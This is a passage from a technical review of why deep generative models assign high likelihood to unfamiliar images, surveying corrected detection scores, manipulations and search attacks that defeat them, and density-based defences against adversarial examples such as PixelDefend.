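The density is higher near the centre, but the volume there is far smaller. Halving the radius multiplies the density by e^1,152 and divides the volume by 2^3,072, or about e^2,129, so the probability falls by a factor of about e^977.

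The typical set of a distribution is the region where nearly all its samples fall. Formally, an input belongs to it if −log p(x) is within a small tolerance ε of the entropy. For N(0, I) in D dimensions the condition becomes

½ |D − ‖x‖²| ≤ ε

which describes a thin shell of radius √D. The point of highest density, at the centre, isn't in it.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, conjecture that unfamiliar images get high densities even though the model would almost never generate them. They illustrate this with a Gaussian centred on a plain grey image, which has the highest density although no sample looks like it. Similarly, their flow trained on clothing gave an all-black image a higher density than any other image they tried, but they never saw the flow generate one. They therefore propose flagging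 inputs whose density is either unusually high or unusually low.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, object that the typical set is an arbitrary way to separate in-distribution from out-of-distribution inputs. If a coin that lands heads 75% of the time is tossed 100 times, the typical set consists of sequences with about 75 heads. It excludes the sequence of 100 heads, although that is the most probable sequence, about 850 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with 75 heads. Replacing one of those sequences with 100 heads gives a set of the same size and slightly higher probability, so size and total probability give no reason to treat 100 heads as the anomaly.

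The objection seems right about the distribution itself. Most people who saw 100 heads in a row would still suspect the coin, because a two-headed coin is plausible and would always give this result. No plausible mechanism favours one particular mixed sequence. Typicality is probably persuasive because people already have simple alternatives like this in mind, but the density of the familiar data doesn't include that information.

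### Changing the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, go further and argue that no density, however accurate, can define an anomaly by itself. If f is invertible, y = f(x) contains exactly the same information as x, but by the change-of-variables formula, the density at y is the density at x divided by |det df/dx|.

The Gaussian example shows how much this can matter if each sample is described by its distance r from the centre and 3,071 angles. In these coordinates, the log-density gains a term 3,071 · log r, plus terms for the angles, which have the same average for both datasets. Familiar samples are twice as far from the centre, so they gain 2,129 nats relative to the foreign ones. The foreign samples' log-density, which was 1,152 nats higher in the original coordinates, is now 977 nats lower. With the same data and a perfect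 model in both cases, the change of coordinates takes a density threshold from getting nearly every pair wrong to getting nearly every pair right.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that a change of coordinates can give inputs almost any density ranking. Their construction starts with a continuous score s(x) that stays above some positive number. It keeps every coordinate except the last fixed and stretches the last at the rate p(x)/s(x). The density at the new point is p(x) divided by this rate, which is s(x). Choosing s = 1 everywhere makes the distribution uniform, so every input has the same density and neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can flag anything.

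Fixing the form of the distribution in advance doesn't help either. For any two points in two or more dimensions, Le Lan and Dinh construct an invertible map that swaps them and leaves the overall distribution unchanged. The map's main step rotates points inside a small ball by an angle that shrinks to zero at the edge. Two flows could therefore both map the same data perfectly to a standard Gaussian but differ in which of two images they place near its centre.

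Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues (2022), in *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations*, tested how changing coordinates affects trained models, because they were concerned about searches for new particles. They trained a continuous flow on two-dimensional background data from N(0, 1) and tested it on signal data from N(1, 1). It detected the signal reasonably well. It failed after a transformation that made the background uniform, and after the transformation tanh(x + 2) it systematically ranked the signal as more normal than the background. On simulated particle collisions, the effects were smaller but not negligible.

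The natural reply is that some coordinates are privileged. Photographs aren't stored in coordinates built from their own density. Linear changes, such as a new unit or a fixed mixing of the colours, multiply every density by the same constant and keep the ranking. Realistic nonlinear changes have a limited effect. Re-encoding brightness with a curve whose slope varies by a factor of two can move two images relative to each other by at most 1 bit per dimension. A shift that large would require one image to have all its pixels where the curve is steepest and the other to have all its pixels where it is flattest. House numbers and photographs both cover a wide range of brightness, so such a curve would shift them by less than this and couldn't close the 1.07-bit gap between them.

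The coordinate argument also doesn't apply directly to discrete data. An autoregressive model gives each stored image a probability, and renaming the images doesn't change that probability. Le Lan and Dinh accept this, but point out that someone still chose which inputs to treat as identical, for example by dividing text into tokens.

Their other answer is that ordinary pixel coordinates can also be misleading. They generate pixels of which about one in 1,000 is white, one in 10,000 is a certain dark grey, and the rest are shades of black. (The paper gives the share of white as 1001⁻³, but its densities are only correct with 1/1001.) Black is 1,000 times as common as white but spread over 1,000 times the volume, so the two have the same density. A density threshold flags only the grey pixels, although the white ones stand out to the eye. But the grey pixels are ten times rarer than the white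 ones, so the threshold is wrong only if "anomalous" means conspicuous rather than rare.

A ratio of two densities avoids the problem because the same Jacobian appears in the numerator and the denominator and cancels. Zhang and Wischik note that a plain density threshold is a ratio test with a constant in the denominator, an interpretation that Christopher Bishop proposed in 1994. Someone who flags low densities implicitly assumes that anomalies are spread evenly over the space of pixel values. Changing the coordinates changes what "evenly" means, so the choice of coordinates is a hidden assumption about what the anomalies look like.

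### The case for estimation error

Zhang and colleagues attribute the high density to model error. They would not expect to draw an image of a house number from the CIFAR-10 distribution even with infinitely many samples. If that is right, the two distributions don't overlap, the true CIFAR-10 density is zero at every house-number image, and any positive density there is an error. A change of coordinates can't explain the error, because a density of zero remains zero. Entropy can't explain it either, because with a perfect model KL(Q‖p) would be infinite and no entropy gap could outweigh it. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem concede this point and accept that poor fit may be part of the explanation.

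A model could assign far too high a density to images of house numbers without ever generating one, because the error can involve very little probability. Moving even 1% of a model's probability onto foreign images barely changes its score on familiar ones, and Zhang and colleagues point out that far less is enough to make the foreign inputs more probable when there are few of them. If the true distribution is uniform over a million inputs, a model has to move only 0.01% of its probability to make each of 100 foreign inputs slightly more probable than any familiar one.

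For images, the misplaced probability can be extremely small. If the house numbers behave like a set of equally probable images, their entropy implies that there are at most 2^(2.06 × 3,072) of them. Glow assigns each one a probability of about 2^(−2.39 × 3,072), so their total probability is at most about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and sampling from Glow would practically never produce one. Removing the misplaced probability would improve the held-out log-likelihood by only around 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ nats, so even if it is a mistake, maximum likelihood training would do almost nothing to correct it.

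PixelCNN++, like RealNVP, can learn to separate familiar from unfamiliar images, but ordinary training doesn't produce this result. When Zhang and colleagues trained it to raise the likelihood of clothing and lower that of handwritten digits, the AUROC rose from 9.7% to 100%, while the log-likelihood of unseen clothing fell only from −1,550 to −1,562 nats.

Their arguments against overlapping distributions are less convincing. They prove that no method can separate two overlapping distributions perfectly, and consider such a limit implausible for photographs and house numbers. But overlapping distributions can be separated almost perfectly, so the limit is no reason to reject overlap. The two Gaussians in the example above overlap everywhere, and a test based on the squared norm still errs less than once in 10¹⁴⁸ trials.

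They also show that when the in-distribution and out-of-distribution data overlap, a worse model can be a better detector of out-of-distribution inputs. They treated a published Glow as the true distribution, drew 40,000 images from it and trained a smaller Glow on them. On fresh samples, the smaller model scored 3.67 bits per dimension, worse than the true density's 3.45. Yet it separated those samples from CelebA faces with an AUROC of 98%, compared with 96% for the true density. This is possible because a density alone isn't the optimal test.

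Le Lan and Dinh reply that even the slightest Gaussian noise makes the supports overlap (the support is the set of inputs where the density is above zero). They are right, but the overlap doesn't make the true density high. If a house number differs from the nearest photograph by 20 brightness levels per pixel value, and the noise has a standard deviation of one level, the log density is about 200 nats per dimension lower at the house number than at the photograph. The uniform noise normally used for dequantisation creates no overlap, because it keeps each stored image in its own cell. Whether the true density is exactly zero seems to matter less than whether it is nearly as high as the model's, which is hard to believe for house numbers.

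### High density with almost no probability

In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) describe the shape that high-density regions around unfamiliar inputs could have. They use local intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which one can move from a point without leaving the high-density region.

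Their example is a mixture of two Gaussians in three dimensions. The familiar data form a thin disc, with standard deviation σ in two directions and a much smaller ε in the third. The unfamiliar data form a needle, with standard deviation σ in one direction and ε in the other two, and the model gives the needle a small share δ of its probability. The density is higher at the centre of the needle than at the centre of the disc whenever ε is below about σδ. With σ = 1, ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the density at the needle's centre is ten times higher, although only one sample in 100 comes from the needle.

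Kamkari and colleagues define the volume around a point as its share of the probability divided by its density. In the example this volume is proportional to

ε³ · (σ/ε)^d

where d is the local intrinsic dimension. Each lost dimension divides the volume by σ/ε, or 1,000 with these numbers. Datasets of images may differ by many dimensions, so the volume around simple images can be tiny.

This also explains why the failure occurs when the unfamiliar data has fewer dimensions than the training data. If it had more, a high density there would come with a large volume and so a large probability, and the model would generate such images. Kamkari and colleagues found that, under a flow trained on images of clothing, handwritten digits had higher likelihoods and lower estimated dimensions than the clothing. They estimated the dimension by counting the directions in which the flow stretches z by more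 than a threshold when it generates an image. The estimate depends on the threshold, which they calibrated on the training data.

Kamkari and colleagues agree with Zhang and colleagues that the supports probably don't overlap, so their account is best read as a description of the model's error rather than an alternative explanation for the high densities. Their account doesn't explain why images of house numbers fall in the faulty region. For that, they rely on Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that flows learn correlations between neighbouring pixels that many kinds of images share.

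They reject poor fit as the cause because the models nearly always gave their own generated samples a lower likelihood than unfamiliar images, and usually lower than real familiar images too. This happened even with models trained on handwritten digits, which researchers had thought were free of the problem.

A model whose generated samples get a lower average log-density than real images seems to fit the data poorly. If the model matched the data, the two averages would be equal. The average is −H(p) for generated samples and −H(P) − KL(P‖p) for real images, where p is the model's distribution, P is the data's and H is entropy. When generated samples average lower, H(p) must exceed H(P), so the model is more spread out than the data. Zhang and colleagues predict this, because a model trained by maximum likelihood cannot give zero density to anything that occurs in the data, which favours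 models that cover too much.

A model's density is exact for the distribution of its own samples, so there are distributions of realistic-looking images under which the exact density is higher for house numbers than for typical samples. High density on unfamiliar inputs can therefore occur without any estimation error, even if error is the better explanation for real photographs.

Diffusion models also have regions of high density that they practically never sample. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) searched for these regions and found images with significantly higher likelihoods than ordinary samples. Many looked like cartoons or blurry pictures, although the training sets contained no such images.

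### Evidence that could decide between them

Nobody can measure the true density of the photograph distribution at an image of a house number, and Zhang and colleagues admit that their assumption of no overlap is untestable. But if the high densities reflected the true distribution, accurate models of different kinds should agree about them. In Kamkari and colleagues' results, with clothing as the familiar data and Omniglot (handwritten characters from many alphabets) as the foreign data, a flow's likelihood has an AUROC of 8.5% and a diffusion model's has 95.2%. These rankings can't both be right, so at least one of the models has a serious estimation error. On photographs and house numbers, however, the two models agree, with AUROCs of 6.3% and 6.4%.

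Agreement between models is weaker evidence of accuracy than disagreement is of error, because models can share a bias. Guth and colleagues report that their estimated log-probabilities don't depend on which images they used for training. This makes random error unlikely, but networks with the same architecture could all be wrong in the same way. Ranking images correctly doesn't prove that a model's densities are accurate either. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) presents experiments in which energy-based models, which learn densities without normalising them, rank unfamiliar images lower but can still assign them inaccurate densities.

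A cleaner test would use artificial images generated by a program whose true density is known. If a flow trained on them gave high density to simpler images that the program can't produce, estimation error would be the only possible explanation. If the flow's densities were accurate and the simpler images still scored higher, the entropy account would be enough to explain the result. Testing the coordinate argument would require retraining the same flow on re-encoded versions of the same photographs. The argument would be much stronger if harmless changes, such as a different brightness curve, reversed the ranking of whole datasets.

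Experiments can't settle what counts as anomalous. Zhang and Wischik think low density is a reasonable sign of an outlier, meaning an input that is extreme for its own distribution, but not of an input from a different source. Zhang and colleagues prove that no test can beat chance against every possible foreign distribution. If every sample from a two-dimensional standard Gaussian is moved onto a diagonal line, keeping its distance from the centre, the samples' densities under that Gaussian have exactly the same distribution as before, so no threshold on density can tell the new data from the old. Even someone with the true density would have to decide which foreign distributions matter before choosing a test.

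## Corrected scores and whether they withstand manipulation

Since 2018, researchers have proposed alternatives to plain likelihood that compute a different score from the same trained density estimator. Each score is based on a different assumption about what distinguishes unfamiliar inputs. Many of them are good at telling photographs from images of house numbers, but altered images are a harder test.

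### Typicality in batches and in single images

In their 2019 paper, Nalisnick and colleagues turned the typical set into a test for a batch of M inputs. The score is the distance between the batch's average negative log-likelihood and the entropy H of the model:

score = | −(1/M) Σ log p(xₘ) − H |

They estimate H by averaging over the training images. Averaging over images generated by the model is closer to the definition but detected unfamiliar inputs markedly worse. This fits Kamkari and colleagues' finding that models usually assign their own samples a lower likelihood than real images. The threshold is the 99th percentile of the scores of many batches of size M drawn from held-out familiar images.

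The test assumes that unfamiliar inputs have an unusually high or low average likelihood. Larger batches help because the spread of the average is proportional to 1/√M, where M is the batch size. Using a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and every batch of ten, with a false alarm rate of about 1%.

Larger batches help much less when the two datasets have similar likelihoods. Under the same Glow, the test flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images in each. Under a Glow trained on CelebA, CIFAR images had an average closer to the training average than held-out faces did, so no threshold could have separated them.

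The same score works for a single image, with M = 1. A related score, from Choi, Jang and Alemi in 2018, leaves out the log-determinant and measures how far the length of z is from √D, the radius of the Gaussian's typical shell. When Nalisnick and colleagues tried a version of it on a Glow trained on clothing, it flagged no batches of handwritten digits, whereas the likelihood version flagged every batch of ten.

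### Ratios, file sizes and ensembles

Ren and colleagues proposed in 2019 to divide the model's density by that of a second, "background" model, which gives the score log p(x) − log p_b(x). In the version that Kim and Yoon tested, the background model has the same settings but trains on images whose pixels are randomly changed with probability 0.2. These changes are meant to destroy what is specific to the familiar images but preserve the general statistics that make simple images likely, so that the effect of those statistics cancels in the score. A given kind of noise is not guaranteed to do this.

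Serrà and colleagues use a file compressor instead of a second model. Their score is −log₂ p(x) − L(x), where L(x) is the size of the compressed image in bits, and a high value marks the image as unfamiliar. A compressor that needs L bits behaves like a model that gives the image a probability of 2^(−L), so the score is also a likelihood ratio. It assumes that simplicity raises an image's likelihood by the same amount under the compressor and the flow. In 2024 Osada and colleagues relaxed this assumption by fitting a mixture of three Gaussians to two numbers per image, the compressed size and log p(z).

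Choi and colleagues also proposed training several models and scoring each input by the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion (WAIC), the mean of the models' log-likelihoods minus their variance. The method relies on separately trained models disagreeing more about unfamiliar inputs. The experiment with five averaged Glows showed that the mean alone doesn't help with house numbers, so the variance would have to outweigh their log-likelihood advantage of about 2,280 nats per image. A standard deviation of 48 nats between models, only 0.02 bits per dimension, is enough. The result therefore depends on tiny differences between training runs, which may be why Nalisnick and colleagues could not replicate the published performance.

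Results for the compressed-size score have also been hard to reproduce. Serrà and colleagues reported an AUROC of 95.0% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Out-of-Distribution Detection with Divergence Guarantee in Deep Generative Models*, got 80.7% with the standard Glow and the same compressor. They note that Serrà and colleagues had changed Glow's padding and removed a layer, but don't know why this would matter. Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, tried Glow and PixelCNN++ with three compressors and never got above 90%.

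### Looking at correlations and paths

A test based on the length of z can't detect whether its values are correlated. If two values each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, their average squared length is 2, the same as for independent values, but the determinant of their covariance matrix is 0.19 instead of 1.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues built a score that picks this up. They fit a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ to a set of n-dimensional vectors taken from z, and compute its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the standard Gaussian:

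½ ( −log |Σ| + tr Σ + μᵀμ − n )

In the example, the correlation alone adds 0.83 nats. To get enough vectors from one image, they split z into 48 vectors of length 16, one for each 4 by 4 channel in their Glow. The score relies on unfamiliar images leaving neighbouring values of z correlated. This is plausible, since Kirichenko and colleagues could recognise the outlines of digits in z.

In continuous flows, one can also measure the path from an input to its z. Flow matching, the common training method, trains the network to move points along straight lines. In *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) therefore expected familiar inputs to follow straighter paths. One of their scores divides the distance between the path's two ends by the path's length, and another averages the cosine of the angle between the movement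 so far and the total movement. They compute both scores on one part of the input and give the network the rest as context.

Cao and colleagues tested the cosine score and the local likelihood on children's speech, using a speech-synthesis model to find mispronounced sounds. On its own, the cosine score was barely better than guessing, with an AUROC of 51.6%, while the local likelihood reached 64.1%. Comparing each score under two conditions, as in a likelihood ratio, raised the cosine score's AUROC to 73.8% and the likelihood's to 66.8%. The improvement thus came from combining the shape of the path with a comparison between conditions. A discriminative speech recogniser still did far better, at 91.5%. They did not test images or manipulated inputs.

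### Flows on pretrained features

Another approach keeps density as the score but fits the flow to a classifier's features instead of to images. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (Cook, Lavoie and Waslander, 2024) describes a small Glow trained on the 512 features that a CIFAR-10 classifier computes just before its output. Each feature vector was scaled to unit length, and inputs with low density were flagged as out-of-distribution. The AUROC was 96.1% against SVHN and 85.9% against CIFAR-100.

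The gain over simpler methods depends on the data. The classifier's highest class probability, used without a flow, gives 88.6% on SVHN and 85.9% on CIFAR-100. With a ResNet50 classifier trained on ImageNet, the flow reached 98.2% on photographs of textures, compared with 90.4% for the best competitor. On photographs of plants and animals it reached only 81.8%, compared with that competitor's 96.4%, and it was also far behind on two sets of scenes.

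Cook and colleagues trained the flow for a single pass through the data, because longer training made detection worse. After 1,000 passes, the AUROC on SVHN fell from 96.1% to 84.4%. Training raised the likelihood of both the house numbers and the photographs, and detection peaked long before the validation loss began to rise. Scaling the features may contribute to this, because it puts every feature vector, familiar or not, on the same sphere. The flow can then keep raising the density there by concentrating its probability more tightly around the sphere.

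### The scores compared

The table gives AUROCs for single images, in per cent. "CIFAR-10 / SVHN" means that CIFAR-10 is familiar and SVHN unfamiliar. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for a Residual Flow and the second for Glow. Most of the numbers come from Kim and Yoon, who ran the competing scores on the same trained flows. The results for the divergence score come from Zhang, Liu and colleagues, and those for the flow on features from Cook and colleagues, who used other Glow models.

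| Score | Year | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | CIFAR-10 / CelebA | SVHN / CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | – | 2.6, 8.1 | 63.5, 51.4 | 99.7, 99.2 |
| Length of z | 2018 | 93.4, 65.4 | 37.8, 63.0 | 99.0, 97.8 |
| Typicality | 2019 | 88.7, 49.3 | 36.3, 42.8 | 99.4, 98.9 |
| Likelihood ratio | 2019 | 85.1, 84.8 | 70.2, 73.3 | 96.4, 10.8 |
| Compressed size | 2019 | 79.4, 87.2 | 62.5, 55.7 | 99.1, 52.7 |
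| Divergence of z | 2020 | 82.6 (Glow) | 85.2 (Glow) | 98.9 (Glow) |
| Mixture of two scores | 2024 | 89.2, 87.4 | 40.5, 61.7 | 99.3, 97.6 |
| Flow on features | 2024 | 96.1 (Glow) | 93.2 (Glow) | – |
| SPEM | 2026 | 99.2, 97.7 | 98.3, 97.8 | 100.0, 99.9 |
| SPEM, noise only | 2026 | 99.4, 99.2 | 98.8, 98.3 | 100.0, 100.0 |
| Similarity, no flow | 2026 | 99.5 | 98.9 | 100.0 |

The choice of flow can matter more than the choice of score. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, typicality gets 88.7% with the Residual Flow but is no better than chance with Glow. When the flows are trained on SVHN, the likelihood ratio detects CIFAR-10 images well with the Residual Flow, but with Glow it ranks nearly all of them as more familiar than SVHN images. There is therefore little reason to trust a correction tuned on one flow when it is applied to another.

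Faces are a useful check because their likelihoods overlap with those of CIFAR-10 photographs. On faces, the two typicality scores mostly do worse than plain likelihood. The only scores above 90% use a network already trained to classify photographs.

### What the flow contributes to SPEM

Kim and Yoon's method, Semantic Proportional Entropy Manipulation (SPEM), uses noise to raise the entropy of unfamiliar images and so lower their likelihood. A detector doesn't know in advance which images are unfamiliar, so SPEM uses a ResNet-152 classifier trained on ImageNet to decide how much noise to add. It compares the test image's features with those of every training image, takes the highest cosine similarity λ, and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation

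σ = α (1 − λ)

to every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The final score is the flow's log-likelihood of the noisy image.

With α = 0.4, the setting for the Residual Flow, any image with a similarity below 0.975 gets noise wider than 0.01. At about that width, noise alone made house numbers score worse than clean photographs. With wider noise, the likelihood mostly reflects the amount of noise. An image with a similarity of 0.8 gets noise twice as wide as one with a similarity of 0.9, which adds one bit per dimension to the noise's entropy. That extra bit nearly cancels the 1.07-bit advantage that house numbers have under Glow.

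The noise-only variant draws noise as SPEM does, but with a smaller α, and passes only the noise to the flow. Kim and Yoon call it striking that this variant detects unfamiliar images as well as SPEM does, and sometimes better. They conclude that entropy matters more than content for a flow's likelihood.

That may be true of the flow, but the result has a simpler explanation. The noise depends on the image only through λ, so the flow's likelihood can't contain any information about the image that λ lacks. The flow only has to estimate how wide the noise is. With 3,072 independent values, the length of the noise vector gives that width to within about 1.3%, so computing the length would work as well as using a flow.

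Across ten dataset pairs and two flows, the noise-only variant never beats similarity alone. Full SPEM beats similarity alone only once, by 99.93% to 99.90%, with the Residual Flow trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-100. Kim and Yoon say they don't claim to outperform similarity, and regard plain likelihood on the same flow as the proper comparison. That comparison shows that noise can repair the ranking, but not that the flow is needed for detection.

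One test of SPEM replaced the real similarities with random ones to isolate the flow's contribution. The random similarities were drawn so that similarity alone would score about 76%. SPEM then scored between 78% and 82%, so the flow added something. But the flow in this test was trained on SVHN, where the Residual Flow's plain likelihood scores at least 99.5% on the same three unfamiliar datasets. The added noise therefore destroyed most of the flow's information. Training the flow on CIFAR-10 instead would make the test more informative about the hard cases.

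Corrupted digits are a fairer test. Kim and Yoon trained on MNIST and tested on copies with 15 kinds of corruption, such as fog, blur and rotation. SPEM and similarity alone scored within one percentage point of each other on 14 of them. The exception was resized digits, where adding the flow lowered the score from 78.8% to 76.8%. Both methods scored only about 62% on rotated digits, so the flow didn't help where the classifier's features failed.

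Changes to the features have much larger effects. SPEM clips unusually large feature values. With the Residual Flow, removing this step lowers its AUROC for CIFAR-100 against SVHN from 93.6% to 84.7%. A nearest-neighbour detector on the same ResNet's features, with no flow, gets 97.1% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 99.3% against CelebA. SPEM's detection performance therefore seems to come almost entirely from the pretrained classifier.

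This also suggests an attack that ignores the flow and perturbs the image until its features resemble those of some training image, which would reduce the noise. Adversarial perturbations can move a classifier's features a long way. Kim and Yoon did not test such an attack.

### Changing the contrast

Zhang, Liu and colleagues showed that typicality fails against a much cruder manipulation. They doubled the contrast of the SVHN images, which gave the images' likelihoods under Glow the same distribution as those of CIFAR-10. The house numbers remain legible, and the manipulation doesn't require access to the model's weights.

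Kirichenko and colleagues' explanation accounts for the size of the effect. Doubling the contrast doubles every difference between neighbouring pixels, and so roughly doubles the error when the flow predicts one pixel from the others, which costs one bit per dimension. Under Nalisnick and colleagues' Glow, that would move house numbers from 2.39 to about 3.39, next to 3.46 for the photographs. (This ignores pixels that reach pure black or white.)

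The next table shows how the typicality test and the divergence score perform on batches of five images. Zhang, Liu and colleagues chose the contrast factors to make the likelihoods overlap.

| Familiar / unfamiliar | Contrast factor | Typicality, before and after | Divergence of z, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 2 | 98.6 → 33.5 | 97.6 → 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 / CelebA | 0.3 | 100.0 → 28.4 | 99.2 → 84.3 |
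| CIFAR-10 / ImageNet | 0.3 | 99.2 → 40.9 | 90.0 → 72.0 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 100.0 → 31.6 | 100.0 → 97.0 |

Typicality falls below 50% because the altered images are closer to the average likelihood than the familiar ones are. Larger batches make this worse. With ten images per batch, the figure for the high-contrast house numbers drops to 27.2%.

No threshold can fix this. Reducing an image's contrast to zero leaves a single colour, which has an extremely high density, while raising the contrast lowers the density. The density changes continuously with contrast, so if changing the contrast can move an image's density from one side of the training average to the other, some level of contrast matches the average exactly. The same argument applies to every score that depends only on the likelihood.

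Testing the length of z instead is no safer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues took a Glow trained on clothing, mapped unfamiliar images to z, rescaled each z to length √D and ran the flow backwards. The resulting images looked much like the originals, even though each z had exactly the typical length.

The divergence score was more robust in both tests. Changing the contrast doesn't make neighbouring values independent, and rescaling z doesn't change its correlations. But the contrast change still weakened the score in three of the four rows above, and the effect is larger when there is only one image to judge. For a Glow trained on SVHN, reducing the contrast of CIFAR-10 images to 12% lowered the single-image AUROC from 98.9% to 72.5%.

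Both manipulations targeted likelihood or length, so neither was an adaptive attack on the divergence score. An attacker who knew about the score would try to remove the correlations from z and then run the flow backwards. Zhang, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that someone could construct such inputs, but say only that this wouldn't necessarily defeat their method.

### Searching for the worst outlier

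Yoon and colleagues replaced fixed manipulations with a search. They start with an unfamiliar dataset and define a family of images that a person would still call unfamiliar. The search then looks for the member of that family that a detector finds most familiar. They used three families:

- geometric changes to a given image, including rotations of up to 45 degrees and shifts of up to 10 pixels
- colour changes to a given image, in brightness, contrast, saturation and hue
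- new images from a generative adversarial network trained on the unfamiliar dataset, controlled by 64 numbers

The search needs only the detector's score, not its gradient. At each step it tries a small random change to the controls. It tends to accept changes that make the detector rate the image as more familiar, but sometimes accepts others to avoid getting stuck. After 2,000 steps it keeps the image rated most familiar. For comparison, Yoon and colleagues also ran a gradient-free search within an L-infinity budget of 0.01, or about 2.5 brightness levels.

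They applied this to 14 detectors with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data. The table gives the AUROC, in per cent, for seven of them with SVHN as the unfamiliar data. NAE is an energy-based model. GOOD, ACET and ATOM are classifiers trained to resist small perturbations of unfamiliar images. CSI compares features that a network learned without labels.

| Detector | Unaltered | Small perturbation | Geometry | Colour | Generated |
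|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | 6.9 | 7.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PixelCNN++ | 7.6 | 7.8 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NAE | 93.5 | 90.0 | 75.5 | 70.4 | 0.5 |
| GOOD | 94.3 | 71.4 | 56.5 | 66.4 | 51.5 |
| ACET | 96.6 | 90.5 | 75.3 | 86.8 | 42.5 |
| ATOM | 99.6 | 99.2 | 90.8 | 97.4 | 61.6 |
| CSI | 99.8 | 63.0 | 94.0 | 99.2 | 89.3 |

Glow and PixelCNN++ were already failing on unaltered house numbers, so the results for faces are more informative. On unaltered CelebA images, Glow had an AUROC of 54.2% and PixelCNN++ had 63.9%. The colour search lowered these to 0.1% and 0.3%. Both models did worst on very blurry images with large areas of nearly uniform colour, which is consistent with their known tendency to assign higher likelihoods to simple images.

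The small perturbations had no effect on either model. Glow scored slightly higher on faces after the attack, at 54.7%. This is almost certainly a failure of the search, which has to adjust 3,072 pixels in random order without gradients. Gradient attacks can raise both kinds of density, as Pope and colleagues found for Glow and Uesato and colleagues for a PixelCNN. The lack of gradients matters much less for colour changes, which involve only four numbers.

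Robustness training helped mainly against the perturbations it covered. ATOM's score barely fell under small perturbations but dropped to 61.6% on generated house numbers. CSI did poorly on small perturbations but well on changes to colour and geometry, probably because its training included similar changes. It also did badly on generated faces, at 48.4%. NAE's collapse on generated images matters more for density estimation, because its 93.5% on unaltered house numbers had suggested that it solved the problem.

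These AUROCs are harsher than ordinary ones because they compare the worst image from each search with ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs. A low AUROC shows that the detector misses some unfamiliar images, but not how often it would miss one. The generator sometimes produced noise instead of a realistic picture during the search. Yoon and colleagues kept these images, reasoning that they clearly weren't CIFAR-10 photographs either.

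They also considered attacking corrected likelihood scores. They left out the likelihood ratio because they couldn't reproduce its published results in their own code, and compressed size because it never reached the 90% on unaltered house numbers that they required of a strong detector. Likelihood regret was too slow because it handles only one image at a time and a search needs thousands of evaluations.

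## Whether low density can expose an adversarial example

Most adversarial perturbations target classifiers, not densities, and a separate density estimator might notice them. The hope rests on three premises:

1. Attacks on classifiers push inputs off the distribution of natural data.
2. A density estimator trained on natural data gives such inputs a low density.
3. A threshold on the density therefore catches them.

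The argument also assumes that the attacker can't avoid the low-density regions, and this assumption has held up worst.

### The evidence from PixelDefend

Song and colleagues proposed in *PixelDefend* that classifiers fail on adversarial examples because such images are improbable under the training distribution, just as a classifier trained on MNIST digits would fail on house numbers.

To test this, they trained a PixelCNN on clean CIFAR-10 images and ranked each suspicious image among the training images. If T of the N training images have a density no higher than the suspicious one, its p-value is

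p = (T + 1) / (N + 1)

With 50,000 training images, an input less probable than all of them gets a p-value of 0.00002. The p-values of clean test images were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be, while those of attacked images were not. The difference was clearest for attacks that make large changes and smaller for DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which look for the smallest change that fools the classifier.

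In one of the paper's own controls, random noise of up to 8 brightness levels also pushed images into low-density regions, but the classifier still labelled 87% of the noisy images correctly, compared with 92% of clean ones. A single gradient step of the same size reduced accuracy to 15%, and several steps reduced it to zero. So low density alone doesn't make a classifier fail, which weakens the explanation that adversarial images fool classifiers because they lie in low-density regions. The PixelCNN detects changes to an image's fine detail, whether or not they mislead the classifier.

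Low density can be a good way to detect adversarial examples when the attacker does not know that density is being checked. When Uesato and colleagues repeated the density test with a threshold that rejects 1% of clean images, it caught 99.7% of the adversarial examples.

### When the attacker knows about the threshold

The detection rate fell from 99.7% to 0% under the attack described earlier, which fools the classifier and raises the PixelCNN's log-likelihood at the same time.

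Fooling both the classifier and the PixelCNN would be hard only if the directions that fool them were opposed. Song and colleagues had expected such an attack to be difficult because the two models have separate parameters, so the direction that fools one is largely unrelated to the direction that fools the other. But this independence helps the attacker, because if the two gradients are perpendicular, a step halfway between them makes 71% as much progress on each goal as a step of the same length devoted to that goal alone.

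They also used the PixelCNN to repair images before classifying them, replacing each value in turn with the most probable one within 16 brightness levels of the original. Against the strongest attack they tried, which could change each value by up to 8 levels, the best version classified 70% of images correctly, compared with 32% for the best defence without the repair step.

Their attempt to attack the whole system failed because the gradients vanished when backpropagated through the repair procedure. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner avoided this problem in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) by replacing the unusable gradient with that of a simpler function. They reduced the accuracy of an ordinary classifier protected by PixelDefend to 9%. The repair step added no robustness to a classifier that already had adversarial training. Uesato and colleagues, using their estimated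 gradients, got a similar accuracy of 10% against PixelDefend.

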